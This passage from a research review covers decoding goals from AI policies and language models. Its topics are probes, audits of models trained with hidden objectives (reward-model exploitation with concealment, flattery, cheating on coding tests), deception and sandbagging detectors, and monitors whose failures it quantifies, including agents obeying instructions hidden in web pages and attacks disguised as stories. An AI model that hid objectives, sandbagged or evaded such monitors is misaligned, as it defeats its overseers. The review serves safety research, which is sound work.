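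On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe labelled 39.1% of the squares correctly, and a two-layer neural network probe labelled 75.7%. The researchers infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. However, the larger probe can do more computation of its own, so its success doesn't show that the rest of the language model can read the same map.

Depending on the size of the grid, the larger probe labelled the true goal square as a goal 83% to 99% of the time. It often labelled several neighbouring squares as goals too, so these figures overstate how precisely it located the goal. The square it rated most likely was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even on 15 × 15 grids.

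They then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map, which suggests that the model mostly acts in line with what the probe decodes. But about 87% were optimal on the true map. The researchers think the decoded maps did slightly worse partly because they had reduced a blurred goal to a single square. When they allowed several possible goal locations, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true map, but allowing more locations also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

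The model's mistakes are more informative. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were correct on the decoded map. Some of these mistakes may have come from a false belief about the map rather than bad planning. Others would be correct on the decoded map by chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid.

The causal evidence is weak. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's move only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Patching a single layer at the kind of tokens the probes had read had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid, so it provides little evidence about where the model stores its goal. The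 researchers call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal link open.

The probes' accuracy also changed as the model reasoned. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were much harder to decode. Before reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

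In another experiment, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than it did with no key in the grid. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association.

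### Neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) look for something closer to a critic inside language models. They give a model problems with known answers and assign a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They then train a probe to predict this reward from the model's activations at each token, bootstrapping as in Q-learning.

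Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's least important inputs. The probe predicted success about as well as before with fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and they call these remaining neurons "value neurons". To test whether the model depends on them, they set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on the MATH-500 maths problems. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, normally scores 75.2%. One of the comparisons used Wanda, an existing method for finding the important parts of a network.

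| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons chosen by Wanda removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

The damage was also selective. Removing the value neurons from the second layer lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points.

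These neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but that doesn't establish that they represent value. If they carried only a forecast of success, removing them should affect the model's confidence more than its ability to do maths. The drop to 1.2% suggests that they do something more basic. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that probes trained on different samples might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations.

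The forecasts are only modestly accurate. Across eight combinations of model and test, the neurons averaged 0.67 at distinguishing questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. Question length scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the neurons on both tests.

Even a probe that predicted reward perfectly would not show what the model's goals are. The researchers labeled correct answers 1. If they had labeled wrong answers 1 instead, a probe trained on the same activations could have predicted that reward just as well, because the labels would only be reversed, but this would not be evidence that the model was trying to be wrong. The probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the model will meet the researchers' standard, which could be true whether or not the model was trying to meet it.

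*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by taking its labels from the models' own choices. The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, let them choose which to complete, and fitted a utility score to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activations at the end of each task's description. Steering along the probe's direction changed which tasks the models chose, which is better evidence of a preference than a forecast of success is. However, the probe's readings flipped sign when a model took on an evil persona, so the preference depended on the model's role.

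### Audits of models with a hidden objective

A decoded goal is hard to check when nobody knows the model's real goal. Researchers therefore train "model organisms", models with a known objective or habit, and see whether someone else can find it. In a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. These teams' methods included inspecting sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret.

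Sheshadri and colleagues extended this work to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and submitted ten guesses per run. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It had a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue.

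Tools that read or edit activations helped the auditing agent only with some models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. In one case, the autoencoder correctly found features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent failed to work out what they meant.

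Asking a model about its goals is no substitute for reading them from its activations. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B with no implanted objective falsely confessed on four of 22 such questions.

Success at these audits may also depend on how researchers implanted the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tried to match how strongly the models showed their quirks, but how easily tools could detect the quirks still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training rather than adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

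A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training could be similarly hard to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours also help with natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that the 2025 audit reported how often its model showed the target behaviour, but not whether the model's activations still resembled those of a normal model. Many of the implanted quirks are also habits, and finding that a model flatters people doesn't show that it plans how to be liked.

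### One goal or many triggers

Sceptics can read these results as evidence that a trained policy has a collection of responses that different situations trigger, rather than a single goal. The maze network heads for the cheese if the cheese is close and for the corner otherwise. The language model drifts towards keys. Ngo and colleagues' definition of an internally represented goal also allows a policy to have several goals, some of which conflict.

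The Sokoban agents are good evidence against the strongest sceptical view, which is that policies have no goals at all and only link observations to actions. The agents assemble routes on boards they have never seen, abandon routes that lead nowhere, and can solve a board sixteen times the size of those in training after one change to their weights. Each step in their algorithm is a local rule that extends a path by one square, so a network made of local rules can still plan towards a distant target.

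The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that the situation triggers a goal and the policy then pursues it with some skill. The maze network, for example, has to find its way around walls whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. Preferences that reverse with a persona also fit this claim, although a stable goal of playing whatever role the instructions describe would produce the same reversal. These experiments don't rule out a broader goal in undiscovered circuits, and Mini and colleagues know they missed some circuits. Their edits worked less well the further the marked square was from the route to the top-right corner. That distance should not have mattered if reaching the marked square were the network's only goal.

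If the weaker version is right, finding one goal in the activations isn't enough to predict what the policy will do. The cheese channels can correctly encode the cheese's location even when the network goes past the cheese to the corner.

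## Could a decoded goal be used for worst-case reasoning?

Even an imperfect reading of a policy's goals could be useful if engineers allowed for its errors. They could decode several goals the policy might be pursuing, work out where each would lead, and plan for the worst. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Decode the goals that the policy may be pursuing.
2. Keep a set of them that contains the real one with a stated confidence, such as 95%.
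3. Predict what would happen if the policy pursued each goal in the set.
4. Score each outcome by the intended reward.
5. Act on the worst score.

Researchers have decoded targets in small networks, attached statistical guarantees to probes, and tested monitors that raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. No published experiment appears to combine all five steps of the procedure, so as a whole it is still a proposal.

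### The size of the set decides the outcome

Suppose a delivery robot is about to set off, and a decoder finds three possible targets:

| Target | Decoder's probability | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| A: the customer's porch | 0.80 | 10 |
| B: the neighbour's porch | 0.15 | 4 |
| C: a charging point across a railway line | 0.05 | −50 |

Halting the robot is worth 3. Letting it go is worth 6.1 on average and 4 in the worst case over A and B, so letting it go is better by either measure. In the worst case over all three targets, letting it go is worth −50, so halting is better. If the decoder's probabilities are right, A and B together cover 95%, so an engineer who raises the required confidence from 95% to 96% would switch from letting the robot go to halting it.

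*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the option with the best worst case within such a set is optimal for someone who wants a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. Here, the guarantee is a value of at least 4 with 95% probability. It doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in the other 5% of cases, so the decision would be the same if C were worth −50 million.

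Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider someone who cares about the average instead. If the set misses the real goal with probability at most α, and something worse lies outside it, the lowest possible average is

worst value inside − α × (worst value inside − worst value outside).

With A and B in the set, this is 4 − 0.05 × 54 = 1.3, so halting is better. The figure is lower than 6.1 because it uses only the 95% guarantee, which allows for the robot heading to B 95% of the time and to C the rest. Letting the robot go is better only if α is below 1/54, or about 1.9%.

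The −50 has to come from the designers, because the decoder estimates only where the robot is heading. If they had forgotten about the railway and valued C at 8, the worst case over all three targets would be 4. The robot would then set off across the tracks even if the decoder worked perfectly.

### Calibrating the decoder

The decoder's probabilities may be wrong. If the true ones were 0.74, 0.15 and 0.11, the average would be 2.5 and halting would be better. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, calibrate probes with conformal prediction, which turns raw scores into sets of answers guaranteed to include the true one at least a chosen fraction of the time.

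To get 95% coverage, an engineer could collect 99 cases in which the real goal is known. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the decoder gave the real goal, so a higher score means a worse error. The 95th smallest score becomes the threshold. In a new case, each possible goal is scored the same way, and the set includes every goal whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, the set contains A and B but not C, which scores 0.95. If the decoder did worse on the known cases and the threshold is 0.96, the set also includes C and the robot stops.

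This works with any decoder, since a poor one just produces larger sets. But the new case must be exchangeable with the known ones, which roughly means it comes from the same source.

The guarantee is also only an average over cases. If the robot heads for C in 5% of cases and the set leaves C out every time, coverage can still be 95%, even though the set fails in the cases that matter. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026), which studies systems that find described moments in videos, reports a milder example. One system's coverage was 88% overall but only 75% in the "long" category. Calibrating separately for each goal would address this, but it requires cases where the robot is known to have headed for C.

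Cases where a policy's goal is known are hard to get. Researchers know the goal with some confidence if they implanted it, but implanted behaviour can be easier to detect than behaviour that arises in normal training. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes a similar problem with probes for truth. The statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a language model may never have learned anything about Bissau. A probe trained on the label "false" may then reflect the researchers' knowledge rather than the model's. Similarly, the label "trained to reach porches" describes the robot's training, but the robot may have learned a different goal.

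The engineer also has to decide what counts as a case. If the robot picks a new target for each trip, each trip can be a case. But if the engineer wants to know which single goal the network learned, a thousand readings from that network count as one case, so calibration would require many other networks with known goals, trained in much the same way.

### Errors that repeated readings can't fix

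Taking several readings can help if the errors are independent. Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study robots that act on goals decoded from a person's brain signals. In their simulations, the robot combines the readings so far and heads for the most likely target. They prove that the total loss stays bounded if each goal produces a different pattern of readings. If two goals produce the same pattern, the loss keeps growing, however accurate the decoder is on the others.

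Overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. Kim and colleagues simulated five decoders that each picked the correct goal out of four half the time, and the worst decoder's loss was seven times the best's. With real brain recordings from one person, two decoders had the same validation accuracy, 35.1%, but one's loss was 9.6 times the other's. The simulation is better evidence, because the two real decoders' accuracies differed on the later test data (48.3% and 34.7%).

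For the delivery robot, confusing A with B matters much less than confusing A with C. If the decoder mistakes C for A because both routes start down the same street, it will probably repeat the mistake each time it takes a reading on that street.

Another difference is that a brain-controlled robot is supposed to do what the person wants, so the decoded goal is also the intended one. A goal decoded from a trained policy may not be what the designers intended, so they still have to judge it.

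### Goals missing from the list

A decoder can choose only among the goals that its designers thought of. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show a similar problem in probes that have only two categories, true and false. These probes often confidently assign one of the two to statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their own probe adds a third category, "neither", and they tested it on 16 language models.

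A goal decoder would need a similar "none of these" category. In some mazes, Mini and colleagues' network went to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner, so a decoder limited to those two goals would have been wrong about where it was heading. But it is hard to collect examples of goals nobody has thought of, or to assign those goals a value. If an unlisted goal could be worth −1,000, letting the robot go would be the better choice under Wang and Dobriban's formula only if the set of A and B left out the real goal less than about 0.1% of the time.

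### Decoding in new conditions

Worst-case reasoning is most useful in unfamiliar conditions, which is also where probes tend to get worse. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe to detect deception in role-playing conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. Probes trained directly on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned the wrong pattern.

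Restricting the probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions in the activations closed most of the gap, but Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the new datasets to choose those directions. When a language model chose directions without such examples, using descriptions of what they seemed to represent, this closed 78% of the gap on one insider-trading dataset and 25% on sandbagging. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions that separate harmful from harmless personas also helps them generalise.

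*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper failure in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, where an attack is a small part of the text. A design that takes the highest average over any short stretch of text missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

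A coverage guarantee can also fail in new conditions, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves lower bounds on coverage when the shift is limited. In image tests, the paper's method lost less coverage but produced larger sets. A larger set would often include C and stop the delivery robot.

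Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. In *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder*, this fully restored coverage when a system moved from one dataset to another. It did not help at all in the opposite direction, because the calibration data lacked the kinds of examples found in the new dataset, and weighting cannot make up for missing examples.

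Goal misgeneralisation makes a goal decoder hard to test. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, so those levels could not show whether a decoder distinguishes "get the coin" from "reach the end". Researchers would have to move the coin and know which goal the agent was pursuing in the changed levels.

### From a goal to an outcome

The policy must also act on the decoded goal. The grid-world probes and the "value neurons" in the previous section show that neither decoding a goal nor finding a causal effect is enough by itself.

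Even a correctly decoded goal doesn't determine which route the robot takes. The value of 10 for A assumes that the robot reaches the customer's porch along the pavement. If it might cross a lawn that matters, the worst outcome of pursuing A is −20, and halting is better even if A is certainly the goal. The third step therefore needs a range of outcomes for each goal, which depends on the policy's skill and its beliefs about the world.

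*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that in the grid-world experiment, 95% of the model's moves on fully open grids were optimal for the decoded map, compared with 66% on the most maze-like grids. Predicting that the model would take the best route to its decoded goal would therefore have been least accurate where navigation was hardest.

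An engineer could predict the behaviour directly instead of decoding the goal. Ashok and May trained probes to predict what a language model would do from its activations before it wrote anything. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence was high. For whether the model would refuse to answer, they made predictions in 15%, 44% and 83% of cases on three datasets, and over 90% of those predictions were right. They did worse when the model's answers were long.

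The formal guarantee is also weaker than these results may suggest. It covers sets of predictions, but in the experiments Ashok and May chose the lowest confidence threshold that gave 90% accuracy on held-out data. When they predicted whether a model would follow a required format, accuracy on one dataset was only 84%.

### Halting or deferring

Stopping the model requires the least from a decoder, because the engineer only has to separate dangerous goals from acceptable ones and doesn't have to alter the network. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple rule that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. The alarm can stop the model or call in a person.

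They choose the threshold using known cases. With 99 safe cases and a target of at most 5% false alarms on average, they would pick the highest threshold that wrongly flags at most four of them. In their tests, this kept false alarms within the target. How many unsafe outputs it caught depended on the score. On maths problems, with about 30% false alarms allowed, a separate model that checks each step caught over 90% of wrong answers, while the language model's own word probabilities caught about half.

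These scores didn't come from decoded goals, but the same rule could use the probability of C. The designers would lose at most 7 from a false alarm, but 53 from missing C. Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but that requires calibration on known unsafe cases.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether activation probes could predict when a language-model agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content. One probe ranked dangerous attempts above safe ones 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. At thresholds meant to allow 10%, two probes had false alarm rates of 19% and 20%. Gao had planned for at least 40 dangerous cases and considers the test too small to be conclusive. On two other benchmarks,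 Gao tested monitors that combined activations with the visible text. At the 5% setting, one caught 64% of high-stakes inputs and the other predicted 72% of the model's refusals.

Gao also calculates how many known cases such guarantees need. To be 95% sure that a threshold gives at most 5% false alarms, an engineer needs at least 59 independent safe cases. Several attempts at the same task count as one case. By the same calculation, to be 95% sure that the robot's set of goals misses the real goal less than once in 54 trips, an engineer needs at least 161 independent cases with known goals, and the threshold must be loose enough to include the real goal in all of them.

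The alarm can also trigger a more careful check. Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a larger language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. These probes classify users' requests rather than the model's goals, but they show that it is practical to use activations to decide when to defer.

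For the delivery robot, deferring could mean asking a person whether it may go. The engineer would have to make it ask early, because halting is worth 3 at the depot but not on the railway line.

### Redirecting the policy

An engineer could also try to change the goal. In small networks, researchers have edited activations to make the maze network go to a chosen square and Sokoban agents follow a different plan. But the maze network sometimes failed to go to the edited location, just as it sometimes failed to go to real cheese. Suppose an edit redirects the delivery robot from C to A 90% of the time and has no effect otherwise. The average value is 4, slightly better than halting, but the worst case is still −50.

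John Wentworth proposes a more ambitious version in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum. He assumes that the network contains a general search process that can look for ways to reach many different targets, and that its internal concepts roughly match human ones. Engineers would find the concept for the target they want, such as "what the user intends", and connect the search process to it.

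If this worked, engineers would know the policy's goal because they had set it, but they would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth thinks they might have to build it from several of the network's concepts and repeat the edit throughout training. He also concedes that the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Commenters on the post doubt that the search could be separated from the goal it was trained for. One gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through moves using specialised rules for judging who is winning. Those rules would be little use if its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answers this kind of objection by arguing that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide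 to reaching any square. The evidence from Sokoban agents gives each side some support, because their planning carried over to a much larger board, but researchers have shown this only for that one game.

Another commenter notes that the method needs excellent tools for reading networks, while some other safety methods still benefit from poor ones. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a network may have concepts for the things people care about, but these could be very fuzzy. Connecting a search to a fuzzy concept would leave engineers unsure what the policy would do in unusual cases.

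In principle, the designers could connect the search to several versions of the concept and have it favour plans that do well under all of them. The network would then do its own worst-case reasoning about what the designers want. This would work only if both of Wentworth's assumptions held and there were a way to combine the versions on a common scale.

### Penalising a goal during training

Engineers could instead use the decoder during training and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it detects C. If this worked, the finished policy would avoid C without needing the decoder when it acts, much as an actor trained with CQL no longer needs its critic. This too is a proposal for decoded goals, not an established method, and training against a decoder's output can make that output stop tracking what it used to measure.
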